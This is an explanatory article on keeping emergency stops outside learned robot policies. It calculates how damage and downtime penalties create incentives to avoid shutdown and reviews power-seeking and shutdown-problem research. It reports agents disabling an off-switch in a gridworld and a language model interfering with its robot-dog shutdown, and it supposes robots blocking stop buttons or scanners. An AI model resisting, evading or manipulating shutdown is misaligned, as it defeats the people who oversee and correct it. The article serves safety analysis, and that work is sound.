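# Keeping emergency stops outside the learned policy of self-protective robots

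## What are an emergency stop and a self-protective robot controller?

An emergency stop is a function that halts a machine to avert or reduce a danger when a person uses a dedicated device, such as a red button or pull cord. A self-protective robot controller is control software built or trained to limit damage to the robot or the loss of its working time. Factories have used emergency stops for decades, and owners have a practical reason to want robots that avoid damaging themselves. But an emergency stop interrupts the robot's work, so a controller trained to avoid losing working time may, under some conditions, learn behaviour that makes a person less likely to press the button or makes the press less effective. To prevent this, engineers usually build the stop as a separate system that the learned part of the robot cannot change.

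Many robots have no learned part. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) divides robot control into five levels. The first level consists of fixed trajectories and simple triggers, and the second of programs that adjust a few parameters to sensor readings. Controllers at the third level use learning, but only for one problem on one set of hardware. The fourth level consists of broadly pretrained models that engineers can adapt to new jobs with little effort, and the fifth would need only an instruction or a demonstration. An engineer can read a fixed program to find out what it does when somebody reaches for the emergency stop button, but this is much harder with a learned controller because nobody wrote its behaviour down.

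### A warehouse robot and its reward

Suppose a robot arm on a wheeled base moves boxes from a conveyor to pallets. Its *policy*, or task policy, is the rule that turns camera images, joint angles and wheel speeds into motor commands. In a learned controller, this rule is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers.

Reinforcement learning sets those numbers by trial and error. The designer writes a *reward*, a number that the training software computes at each step, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards actions that bring more of it. Suppose a step lasts one minute (real controllers act many times a second, but minutes keep the arithmetic short). The designer might choose these figures:

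- +1 for each box moved;
- −0.5 for each minute in which the robot does no work, a *downtime penalty*;
- −100 each time the robot suffers damage or overloads a joint, a *damage penalty*.

Training proceeds in *episodes*. Here, each episode is a simulated shift that ends after 480 minutes, or earlier if an event the designer has chosen as an ending occurs, such as a breakdown. The simulator then resets and starts another shift, perhaps many thousands of times.

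The algorithm does not look at each minute's reward alone. It adds up the rewards still to come, usually with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a box moved now counts as 1, one moved an hour from now as about 0.55, and one moved in the last minute of the shift as less than 0.01. A γ closer to 1 gives the distant future more weight. The sum G is the *return*. The *value* of a situation is the average return the robot can expect from there if it keeps following a given policy. For a robot that moves one box a minute without mishap, the value is about 99 at the start of the shift and 1 when one minute is left.

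The damage penalty affects the policy through the same calculation. Suppose the robot can lift two boxes at once, with a 2% chance of overloading a joint. Ignoring repair time, a double lift has an average reward of 2 − 0.02 × 100 = 0, compared with 1 for a single box, so training pushes the policy towards single lifts. If the penalty were 10 instead of 100, the average reward for a double lift would be 1.8, and training would favour double lifts.

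None of this requires the robot to fear damage or have any concept of it. The reward is a number in the training software and doesn't need to be computed once the robot is at work. The policy keeps the tendencies that the reward shaped. When engineers say a robot has a "reason" to do something, they need only mean that doing it leads to a higher expected return under the training reward.

### Reflexes, penalties and instructions

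The idea of a robot that protects its own body goes back to Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot". Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026) recall in *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* that the play's robots feel almost no bodily pain, and so fail to protect themselves until a Dr. Gall makes them sensitive to it. The modern counterpart is *artificial nociception*, which uses sensors and software to detect potentially damaging stimulation and encode it as a signal. Babayeva and colleagues distinguish this from felt pain. A pressure reading above a threshold is only information, so whether a controller is self-protective depends on how it responds to the reading.

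The simplest self-protective controller is a fixed reflex. When someone touches the skin-covered arm that Babayeva and colleagues built hard enough, it interrupts its task, withdraws, then returns to its earlier position and resumes. Engineers specified this sequence in advance. A reflex like this doesn't consider future consequences, so it can't work out that pressing a stop button on the wall would leave boxes unmoved. It can still be dangerous. In some postures, one of the reflexes the team tried swung part of the arm towards the person touching it.

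With a damage or downtime penalty in training, by contrast, the designer chooses what reduces the robot's reward, and the robot learns how to avoid it. The warehouse robot may learn to lift one box at a time, steer round a bad patch of floor or keep clear of forklifts, even if the designer never thought of these behaviours. A damage penalty depends on harm to the robot's body, while the downtime penalty, as written above, depends on how long the robot is idle. It subtracts the same half point a minute whether the cause is a flat battery, a jammed conveyor or a person who has just stopped the robot.

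Self-protection can also come from an instruction. Some robots now run on language models or on related models that take in text and images. Kube and colleagues distinguish models for control, which issue motor commands directly, from models for planning, which produce sub-goals for other controllers to carry out. Some systems do both. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, gives the example of a robot told to clean up a spill in the kitchen. The model has to interpret that particular room, work out what the speaker wants and form a plan as it goes. An owner could add a line such as "keep yourself in good working order", with no numerical penalty like −100 attached. How far the robot then goes to protect itself depends on how the model interprets the line and on what it learned in training about machines, damage and being switched off. This makes the robot's behaviour harder to predict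 from its specification than in the other two arrangements.

A language-model controller need not be self-protective by design, though. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog, using the dog's camera to see. The experimenters gave the model the task of patrolling and placed a large red shutdown button in the room. Nobody had told the model to protect the dog, so such an instruction can't explain anything it did about the button.

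Any of these designs can use a nociceptive signal. The same signal from an overloaded joint can trigger a reflex, subtract 100 from the reward during training, or appear as a line of text in a language model's input.

### Normal, protective and emergency stops

An *interruption* is any event in which a person or a safety system overrides or halts the policy. Stops are the most common kind, and machine safety rules distinguish several types of stop.

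When a supervisor presses the ordinary stop control at the end of a shift and the warehouse robot parks, that is a normal stop. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the machinery law that takes effect on 20 January 2027, requires a control that brings the machine safely to a complete stop and takes priority over the start controls. Once the machine has stopped, the energy supply to its actuators (the motors and other parts that move it) must be cut off. The law also allows an "operational stop" that leaves the energy on where the work requires it, if the control system monitors and maintains the standstill.

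A worker now steps into the aisle where the robot is driving. A laser scanner detects the worker and the robot halts without anyone pressing a button, which is called a protective stop. The OPC Foundation, an industry body that publishes data-exchange standards for industrial equipment, uses the definition from the robot safety standard ISO 10218, which describes a protective stop as an interruption that allows motion to stop for safeguarding and keeps the program's place so that it can restart easily. The *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots, a large maker of robot arms that work beside people, lists light curtains and safety scanners as typical triggers. On the company's robots, the motors keep their power during the stop while the safety system checks that the robot stays still. Work can resume automatically or after a manual reset, depending on the installation.

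If a stack of boxes starts to tip towards a colleague, someone can hit the robot's red emergency stop button. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard on emergency stops, defines the emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers to avert or reduce hazards to people, damage to machinery or damage to work in progress. It must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, without impairing other protective functions such as the release of trapped people. The stop holds until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset may permit a restart but not start the machine. On Universal Robots' arms, the button brings the robot to a controlled halt and then removes power from its drives, which is one of several stop categories that the standards recognise. The company reserves the button for emergencies and advises against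 routine use.

The ISO definition of an emergency stop covers damage to the machine itself. A worker who presses the button because the arm is about to swing into a steel rack is protecting the robot, so the damage penalty also favours stopping. The downtime penalty still applies. In the example, a two-minute protective stop loses the robot two boxes and adds one point of penalty, a total loss of 3 points before discounting, and an emergency stop that takes ten minutes to clear loses it 15. The collision would have lost it 100 points, but the training software counts that avoided loss only if its simulator represents the collision that the stop prevented.

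The European Union calls emergency stop devices a backup to other safeguards and does not require them on machines where they would not reduce the risk. The standard does not treat them as the main protection either. Guards, scanners and speed limits are meant to keep people from needing the emergency stop.

### Safety functions, safe states and the safety controller

Protective stops and emergency stops are both *safety functions*. ISO defines a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase risk. The European Union similarly ties the term to a protective measure whose failure could increase the risk that the measure was meant to reduce. The standard for electric drives, which Schneider Electric quotes in its glossary, defines a safety function by its purpose, which is to achieve or maintain a *safe state* with respect to a specific hazardous event. The purpose is more useful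 for discussing how to stop robots, but the failure test helps classify cases. If the warehouse robot's gripping routine fails, boxes stay on the conveyor and no one is harmed, whereas a failure of the scanner's stop may hurt the next person in the aisle. A reflex that saves the arm's gears is therefore not automatically a safety function, since its failure may damage only the gears.

The OPC Foundation defines a safe state as "a defined state of the robot which is free of hazards". For a wheeled robot on a flat floor, that may just mean standing still with the brakes on and the motors unpowered. A safe state is harder to reach if the robot's arm is holding a heavy box overhead, because the European Union also requires that nothing the machine holds should fall. A robot that balances on two legs may not be able to reach a safe state just by losing power. These definitions were developed for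 factory machinery and don't fit all newer machines equally well. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that work on adapting the key safety standards lags behind the technology.

*Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), an introductory guide to the general standard on the subject, calls a system *safety-related* when it has to perform specific functions to keep risks at an accepted level. On a robot, this system is the *safety controller*, dedicated hardware and software that carries out the safety functions separately from the task policy. In the warehouse robot, the red button and the scanner connect to the safety controller. When someone presses the button, the safety controller cuts the power needed to carry out motor commands, so any commands the policy keeps sending have no effect. This works whether or not the policy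 has learned to obey the button. For robots that run on large AI models, Barez likewise asks for safety layers that do not depend on the AI being right, including a physical emergency brake.

### Whether the robot stops, and whether anyone stops it

Two questions recur throughout this subject. Does the robot stop once something triggers the emergency stop, and does the robot affect whether anything triggers it?

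Machine safety engineers have long worked on emergency stops. Under the European Union's requirements for control systems, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. A safety controller outside the learned policy is designed to meet that requirement whatever the policy does, and engineers can test it by pressing the button and measuring how long the robot takes to stop.

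The second question concerns what happens before someone presses the emergency stop. A person has to notice the danger, reach the device and choose to use it. To make that easier, European Union rules call for a device that is visible and quick to reach, and ISO calls for a design that lets people press it without thinking through the consequences. Those provisions cover the button and the effect of pressing it, but a mobile robot with a learned policy can also change the circumstances around the button, for instance by leaving a pallet in front of it or by working where the supervisor cannot see. It can do so without touching the safety controller's wiring, and the stop will still pass its test.

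It is sometimes good for a robot to influence the trigger. A warehouse robot that slows down near people and gives them a wide berth will set off fewer protective stops, as its owner hoped. But a robot that parks so that a stack of boxes blocks the scanner's view will also set off fewer, so a log that records only the number of stops isn't enough to distinguish the two behaviors.

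## When does a penalty on damage or downtime give a robot reason to avoid being stopped?

A robot has a reason to avoid a stop when its training reward makes carrying on worth more than standing idle and it can influence the stop. A downtime penalty that counts stops as idle time always makes avoiding them more rewarding. A damage penalty does the same if stopping damages the robot, but has the opposite effect if stopping prevents damage. The formula for the return is enough to calculate the size of these effects.

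### The price of a permanent stop

The warehouse robot earns 1 point a minute for moving one box. If we ignore the penalties and the end of the shift for now, its value V is this minute's point plus the discounted value of being in the same position a minute later. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, V = 1 + 0.99V, so V = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

Now suppose that each minute carries a 1% chance that someone switches the robot off for good, after which it earns 0. It reaches the next minute still running with probability 0.99:

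V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V

V = 1 / (1 − 0.9801) = 1 / 0.0199 ≈ 50.3

The risk lowers V by about 49.7 points. The robot could spend 34 minutes moving no boxes, with the 1% risk still present, and end up with a higher V if it used that time to make itself impossible to switch off (0.9801³⁴ × 100 ≈ 50.5). Even halving the risk to 0.5% a minute would raise V to about 66.9.

The same 1% risk removes a larger share of the robot's value when the discount factor is closer to 1. With γ = 0.9, it lowers the value from 10 to about 9.2, a loss of 8%. With γ = 0.999, it lowers the value from 1,000 to about 91, a loss of 91%. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves more generally that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence whether someone presses its shutdown button later. Thornley calls this trade-off worrying because an agent needs some patience to be useful.

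### What the penalties add

Suppose next that the permanent stop also damages the robot, and that the designer charges 20 points for it:

V = 1 + 0.99 × (0.99 × V − 0.01 × 20)

V = 0.802 / 0.0199 ≈ 40.3

Preventing stops is now worth 59.7 points. A stop might do the full 100 points of damage from the warehouse example if, for instance, a legged robot collapsed when its motors lost power. V would then drop to about 0.5, and the risk of a stop would cancel nearly all the value of working.

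Penalties of that size are not unusual. In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a car-like robot learns to get out of tight spaces with a reward of 500 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −500 for a crash. The paper justifies the large penalties partly by the damage a real collision can do to the robot and its sensors. These penalties are for hitting walls, so the robot would incur them when a person stops it only if the stop led to a collision or crash.

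Most stops are temporary, which shrinks the incentive. If the robot resumes work after ten minutes, a stop delays its future rewards and doesn't cancel them:

V = 1 + 0.99 × (0.99 × V + 0.01 × 0.99¹⁰ × V)

V = 1 / 0.0109466 ≈ 91.4

Preventing these stops is worth only 8.6 points, or about eight minutes of lost work. The downtime penalty of 0.5 a minute adds a charge of about 4.8 points to each stop after discounting:

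V = 1 + 0.99 × (0.99 × V + 0.01 × (0.99¹⁰ × V − 4.78))

V ≈ 0.9527 / 0.0109466 ≈ 87.0

That makes prevention worth 13.0 points, 50% more, because the robot now loses 1.5 points per stopped minute instead of 1. Damage has a bigger effect. If each ten-minute stop did 20 points of damage and there were no downtime penalty, V would be about 73.3 and prevention would be worth 26.7 points, three times as much as for a harmless stop.

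Penalizing damage that happens during ordinary work has the opposite effect. Suppose each minute of work carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage with a 100-point penalty, an average loss of 0.1 points a minute, and the designer has forgotten to reward the robot for moving boxes. Working forever is then worth −0.1 / 0.01 = −10. With a 1% chance per minute of a permanent stop worth 0, the value is −0.1 / 0.0199 ≈ −5.0. The robot's expected score is therefore higher with the risk of a stop than without it, and highest if someone switches it off at once, which is worth 0.

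With the box reward restored, the robot earns 0.9 points a minute on average, and it loses 44.8 points to the risk of a permanent stop instead of 49.7. So a penalty for everyday damage slightly weakens the robot's reason to avoid a stop, and a penalty for damage that a stop would prevent can give it a reason to accept one. A robot that otherwise works without interruption loses about 9.6 points from a ten-minute stop. If the arm has more than a 9.6% chance of hitting a steel rack this minute, and the penalty for hitting it is 100 points, the robot scores higher on average with a stop that prevents the collision. The downtime penalty raises that threshold to about 14.3%. A danger to a worker doesn't affect the calculation unless the designer has added a term for it.

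For permanent stops, one formula covers all these cases. Write W for the value of working without any risk of a stop, S for the value of being stopped, and p for the chance of a stop at each step:

gain from removing the risk = (W − S) × γp / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the last factor is about 0.497. The gap W − S is 100 for the harmless stop, 120 for the stop with a 20-point penalty, and −10 for the robot penalized only for damage. Multiplying each gap by this factor reproduces the incentives of 49.7, 59.7 and −5.0. The sign of the incentive depends only on the gap, so neither the damage penalty nor the downtime penalty alone determines it.

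The incentive disappears only if W and S are equal. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) makes this point for the case where shutdown gives a return of 0. Unless the agent's expected future reward is also 0, it can do better by either preventing the shutdown or causing it.

A reward for being stopped could offset the value of the lost work, but the right amount is hard to compute and has to be given in the right states, according to *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017), a paper on robots that learn to interfere with their kill switches. In the eight-hour shift, for example, the value of the remaining work falls from about 99 points to 1. A flat reward of 50 for a permanent stop would therefore leave the robot with a reason to avoid the stop until about 69 minutes before the shift ends, and a reason to seek it after that.

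### Agents that seek a stop

The damage-only robot is an example of a wider result. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies an idealised agent that knows the exact probability of each outcome and maximises its expected reward. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no action, and shows that the agent treats death like a state worth 0. If its rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately. If they are all negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

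Adding the same number to every reward normally leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged, but here behaviour changes because the reward for death stays at 0 while all the others shift. Subtracting 1.1 from the warehouse robot's reward for each working minute lowers it from 1 to −0.1, at which the robot prefers to be off. If the designer also subtracted 1.1 from the reward for each stopped minute, the robot would again prefer to keep working.

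Many rewards used to train robots include penalties for effort or jerky movement. If these outweigh the positive terms, a robot can get a higher total reward by ending the episode early. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains walking robots on human motion, adds a constant positive reward at every step to discourage early termination and keep the total positive. This gives the robot a reason to stay upright. It may also give the robot a reason to avoid being stopped by a person, depending on whether the training data records the stop as the end of an episode.

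Some researchers suggest using the preference for termination as a safety measure. Martin and colleagues tentatively propose it as a tripwire, since an agent that wants to end its own operation would do so once it became capable enough, though they accept that such an agent would itself be a risk. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. The usual objection is that such a system would manipulate people into shutting it down. A warehouse robot, for example, could get itself stopped by driving at a worker until its scanner trips. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this objection.

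The way an agent learns can also give it a reason to avoid being stopped. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that should shut down but confuses reward with value, so that steps towards shutdown become rewarding in themselves. The agent may then stay on to keep taking those steps. An engineer who wants a robot to be neutral about stops would therefore have to check what it has learned as well as the reward.

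### Three conditions for learning to avoid stops

If the gap W − S is positive, avoiding stops would increase the robot's reward. The robot will learn to avoid them only if three other conditions hold.

A penalty on damage or downtime gives a robot reason to avoid being stopped only if stops occur in training or the controller can predict them. If the simulator never stops the robot, stops never reduce its reward, so training gives it no reason to avoid them. In a small simulated world that Riedl and Harrison built, the agent learned to disable its button only when interruptions happened while it was still learning. A controller built on a language model may be able to predict from text about machines that a red button will halt its work, even if it was never stopped during its training as a robot.

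The robot must also be able to change the probability of a stop. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind that can't interfere with anyone's ability to turn it off. A robot arm bolted inside a cage, with its stop button outside, is similarly limited. A mobile robot has more options, such as blocking the button with a pallet.

Finally, learning must credit that action with the reward it saves. Riedl and Harrison describe how this could happen by accident. A robot tries random actions, and one of them blocks the button. That trial runs longer and earns more, so the algorithm makes the action more likely. The robot needs no information about what the button does. If it happened to lock a door and that kept the operator out, the algorithm would reinforce that too.

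Training can fail in several ways to credit an action that blocks a stop. The policy may be fixed before the first stop. The blocking action may be so rare in training that the algorithm never samples it, or its benefit may come so late that discounting and chance variation hide it. Engineers can also record interruptions in the training data so that the loss never counts against earlier actions.

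A robot that plans while it works can arrive at the same behaviour by comparing the predicted results of its actions, so it can choose the pallet manoeuvre without having tried it. Thornley models such an agent with three options: leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it. If its preferences meet certain conditions, the agent will try to prevent the press when it prefers the button unpressed, and try to cause it when it prefers the button pressed. One condition is that the agent doesn't mind the interference itself. Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that an agent that cares about people's preferences would mind, at least once someone had asked it to shut down.

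### The power-seeking theorem and its critics

Each result so far has depended on a particular reward. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what holds across reward functions in general. Their theorem applies to a finite Markov decision process, a model with a finite number of situations, called states, and actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function gives every state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy, one that no other policy can beat. In the version of the theorem about shutdown, the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, and shutdown is a state it can never leave.

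Turner and colleagues define what "most" reward functions favour by taking any reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. One outcome tends to be optimal over another if it is the better of the two in at least as many of these shuffles as it is the worse. Suppose a robot can end up parked in any of three bays or switched off, and the four states have different rewards. Of the 24 ways to assign the rewards, 6 give the highest to the off state and 18 give it to a parking bay. The proof uses the fact that whenever off is best, swapping its reward with a bay's makes that bay best, so the assignments that favour off can never outnumber the rest.

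An optimal robot might pass through one bay on its way to another, but it can't pass through the off state, so in those 18 cases it must avoid shutdown altogether. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind tend to avoid shutdown because staying on keeps more options open. They also prove a version that holds at every discount factor, but it needs a stricter symmetry, in which the futures open after one action include a copy of those open after the other.

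Later papers sometimes overstate the result. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) says that the optimal strategy is to avoid shutdown for almost all reward functions, and that a randomly drawn one has no chance of being an exception. Turner and colleagues proved a weaker result. In the parking example, a quarter of the shuffles favour being off, and so does the damage-only reward, without any special construction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) correctly says that the theorem covers most reward functions under symmetry assumptions, not all of them.

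*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) raises deeper objections. One concerns the step from avoiding shutdown to seizing resources and disempowering humanity, which Turner and colleagues offered only as a conjecture. That step matters to arguments about catastrophe, but an emergency stop can fail even if a robot only avoids shutdown.

Another of Thorstad's objections does apply to robots. Thorstad replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. The same counting argument then implies that most agents will enter Dreamland and stay there. In the parking example, with nine such states alongside the three bays, one of the nine would have the highest reward in three quarters of the shuffles. The warehouse itself would be unchanged, so the count depends partly on how the modeller divides up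 the possibilities.

Thorstad also argues that counting shuffles reveals little about any given agent, because the agent has its actual values, not shuffled ones. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward. For a warehouse robot with a written reward, the earlier calculation is more informative than the theorem because it uses the actual numbers, but the theorem is more useful when nobody knows what a controller has learned to pursue.

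Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to cover that case. They assume that training gives the agent a goal drawn at random from all the goals that fit its behaviour in training, then place it in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. If it can reach n states that it can keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of those goals lead it to avoid shutdown, or three quarters when n is 3. The proof also requires non-negative rewards, a high discount factor, and a new situation from which the agent can't get back to any state it saw in training.

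Thorstad mainly objects to the random draw. Training teaches general features, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never seen an albino snake. The theorem's last assumption is also hard to satisfy in a warehouse. A robot that turns into an unfamiliar aisle can usually drive back to a familiar one, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

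All of this depends on whether trained policies resemble optimal ones. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks the agent sees only part of its situation. *The Veto Variable* adds that Turner has since argued that reward is not what trained policies optimise. The finished policy may never calculate how many fewer boxes it would handle if stopped. If no simulated robot ever left a pallet in front of a stop button, the policy may not have learned to do so, however much reward it would bring.

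A learned policy can also be more cautious than its designers want. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) describes a legged robot whose training episodes end when its torso touches something, and may end when it tilts too far. When the robot trains from scratch to cross narrow beams or stepping stones, it usually stops before reaching them to avoid falling, and with only a reward for following speed commands, it never crosses. This example involves falls rather than emergency stops. According to *The Veto Variable*, whether advanced AI systems represent shutdown itself as a cost is still an open empirical question.

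## Have trained agents and robots been seen to avoid being stopped?

A simulated agent has learned to disable its own interruption mechanism, and language models have interfered with a shutdown, in one test while controlling a robot dog. Neither result involved a deployed robot that had learned to avoid damage. Some robots have been trained to avoid damage, but the training their designers describe doesn't include anyone pressing a stop button.

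### Penalties in current robot controllers

Papers on walking robots often list every reward term with its weight, which sets how much the term counts. The small humanoid in *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) earns up to 2 points a step for matching its commanded speed. It loses 10 for each joint that reaches its limit, and another 10 if an arm, the body or the head makes a contact that ends the episode. *T-GMP* (2026) gives a humanoid up to 5 points for matching its commanded speed and subtracts 200 when an episode terminates. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) penalizes the robot when a foot lands with more than 1,100 newtons of force, and the penalty grows with the square of the excess. These weights can't be compared between papers, because each matters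 only relative to the other terms in the same reward.

Some controllers serve only to limit damage. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) trained a humanoid to limit damage when it falls. Their reward penalises joints that hit their limits and contact forces anywhere on the body, with an extra penalty for forces on the head, torso and pelvis. The reason they give is that a robot with one broken part stops working, waits for repair and loses its owner money. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) weighted contact forces by how fragile and costly each part is, giving the head and hands a weight of 1,000, the shoulders 1 and the torso 0.5. In simulation, their policy cut the peak contact force by 68% compared with leaving the walking controller on during the fall. It also worked on a real Unitree G1,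 a full-scale humanoid.

Downtime penalties are less natural for walking, because a robot rewarded for matching a commanded speed gets the full reward for standing still when the command is zero. They are more common when a robot arm has a task to finish. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the robot gets 10 points for completing its task and loses 0.05 at each step that doesn't complete it, so 200 steps of delay cancel out the reward.

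### Training without stops

A policy can learn from these penalties to avoid stops only if it encounters stops during training. Shi and colleagues varied the robot's starting posture and speed, pushed it with up to 850 newtons, and disabled one of its hip motors. Meng and colleagues caused falls in six ways: sensor noise, pushes, slips, trips, control delays and errors in the robot's physical model. Neither list includes a person pressing a stop. Meng and colleagues' training episodes also last only 40 steps, or 0.8 seconds at the speed the policy runs on the robot, which is too short to influence anyone's decision to press a button.

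A power cut would have scored badly under these rewards. As a comparison, Shi and colleagues let the simulated robot fall with no motor torque, much as it would if an emergency stop cut the power at once. This did worse than every other method on all three of their damage measures.

In most walking simulations, the closest equivalent to a stop is the end of an episode. *AGILE* (Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues, 2026), a set of tools for training humanoids, addresses the problem of robots that end an episode early to escape negative rewards. Designers usually add a fixed penalty for falling, but the penalty must make falling worse than continuing from every state. If continuing is worth −30, falling is still the better choice with a penalty of 10.

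Zhao and colleagues instead credit the robot at the end of an episode with the expected value of continuing. They then subtract 5 for a bad ending such as a fall, add 5 for a good one such as reaching a goal, and change nothing for a neutral one such as running out of time. They calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.99, the 5 points have the effect of a 500-point shift in value. A designer who added emergency stops to the simulation would have to choose between scoring them like timeouts, which would give the robot no reason to avoid them, and scoring them like falls, which would give it a strong reason to.

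After training, engineers export the policy to the robot. If they freeze its parameters there, the policy can't learn from emergency stops, however often someone presses the button.

None of these papers reports a deployed robot that resisted a stop. This is only weak evidence that damage penalties are harmless, because the policies had little chance to learn to resist. A case involving a warehouse robot, for example, would also be more likely to appear in an accident report or a manufacturer's service records than in a research paper.

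### Learning on a real robot while a person supervises

A person usually watches a physical robot during training and takes over when something goes wrong. These interventions end up in the training data, and some methods penalise the robot for them.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used human interventions as the entire reward. The robot loses 1 point for the step before a person takes over and gets 0 for every other step. The reasoning is that people can often see a mistake more easily than they can correct it. For example, a safety driver who brakes just before a collision shows that something had already gone wrong, even though braking doesn't show the car how to drive well.

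Using this method, a real robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance, guided by camera images and a person with a 3D mouse. It reached 100% success within six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds. In a simulated pen-turning task, interventions became rarer as the policy improved. Luo and colleagues also describe a navigation system that Kahn and colleagues built in 2020, which learned to predict where its user would halt the robot and then avoided those situations.

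These robots learned to avoid being stopped by making fewer mistakes, as their designers intended. But the reward in *RLIF* doesn't depend on how the robot avoids an intervention. An arm that reduced interventions by blocking the operator's view would score just as well. The arm in the experiment had little opportunity to try this, since it was working on a peg or a cloth while the operator with the mouse watched.

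The method also depends on people intervening because the robot acted poorly. When Luo and colleagues made simulated interventions random, the average score on the pen task was 35, compared with 78 when interventions mostly followed poor actions. If an operator stopped a real robot because a visitor had walked into the room, the robot would still lose a point for whatever it had just done.

Recent methods combine this idea with a reward for the task. *GAINS* (2026) gives 10 points for success and subtracts 1 either for a safety violation or for the step before an intervention. On real robots it also subtracts 0.05 for each ordinary step, so the penalty for an intervention equals that for 20 steps of delay. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over several steps before the intervention, with the largest share on the last one, because earlier actions are less certain to have contributed. It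 penalises only a limited number of interventions in each episode, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for success. Spreading the penalty backwards helps the algorithm learn which early actions led to an intervention, but it could equally help the algorithm learn which ones prevented it.

*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, developed by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. Its reward is −1 for every step until the task is finished, 0 for finishing and a large penalty for failure. The reward has no term for interventions. When a person takes over to correct the robot, the training software marks the person's actions as good ones to imitate, and it can also keep the robot's own actions from the same episode as training data.

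| Method | Each ordinary step | End of the task | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 0 | No reward | −1 on the step before |
| *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* | −0.05 | +10 for success | No separate penalty |
| Amin and colleagues | −1 | 0 for success, large penalty for failure | No separate penalty; corrections count as good actions |
| *GAINS* | −0.05 on real robots | +10 for success | −1 on the step before |
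| *Res-HIL* | 0 | Reward for success, penalty for failure | Penalty on several steps before |

A reward that leaves out interventions can still favor some interruptions and penalize others. Amin and colleagues' reward subtracts 1 point for each step, whoever is in control, so a correction that gets a shirt folded sooner improves the score. If training counted the time spent halted, an emergency stop would lower the score by 1 point per step, and the episode would count as a failure if the robot then missed its time limit (200 seconds for a T-shirt). The team repeatedly runs the robots and retrains the model on the recorded data, so stops could affect later versions if the team kept those episodes.

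### The off-switch gridworld

A clearer case of an agent learning to avoid a stop comes from an off-switch test that Leike and colleagues built in simulation in 2017. The agent moves one square at a time through a warehouse represented as a small grid. It gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The direct route passes through a narrow corridor, where one square has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent to keep it from colliding with imaginary warehouse workers. An interrupted agent has to stay on that square, still losing 1 point per step, until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption, but reaching it requires a detour.

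The agent scores much higher on average if it uses the button. An interrupted episode scores −100 and an uninterrupted one less than 50, so an agent that ignores the button averages below −25. An agent that uses it reaches the goal every time and loses only a few points to the detour. The reward includes no penalty for damage. The agent avoids interruption because it keeps losing points while it stands still, so this is a simple version of the downtime penalty.

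Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each from 20 random starting points, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow ignored the interruptions and took the direct route, as theory had predicted, but only after the team changed how it recorded interruptions, so that Rainbow learned from the move that happened instead of the one it had chosen. The two agents had the same reward in the same warehouse, and behaved differently because of how they learned.

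The experiment shows that a common algorithm can learn to disable a stop without being told to. But the designers put the button within a few steps of the agent, made it work every time and gave the agent a million steps to find it. A physical robot would rarely get so many chances to discover that some action keeps people from stopping it.

### Language models and shutdown

In Palisade Research's robot-dog test, the language model interfered with its own shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials.

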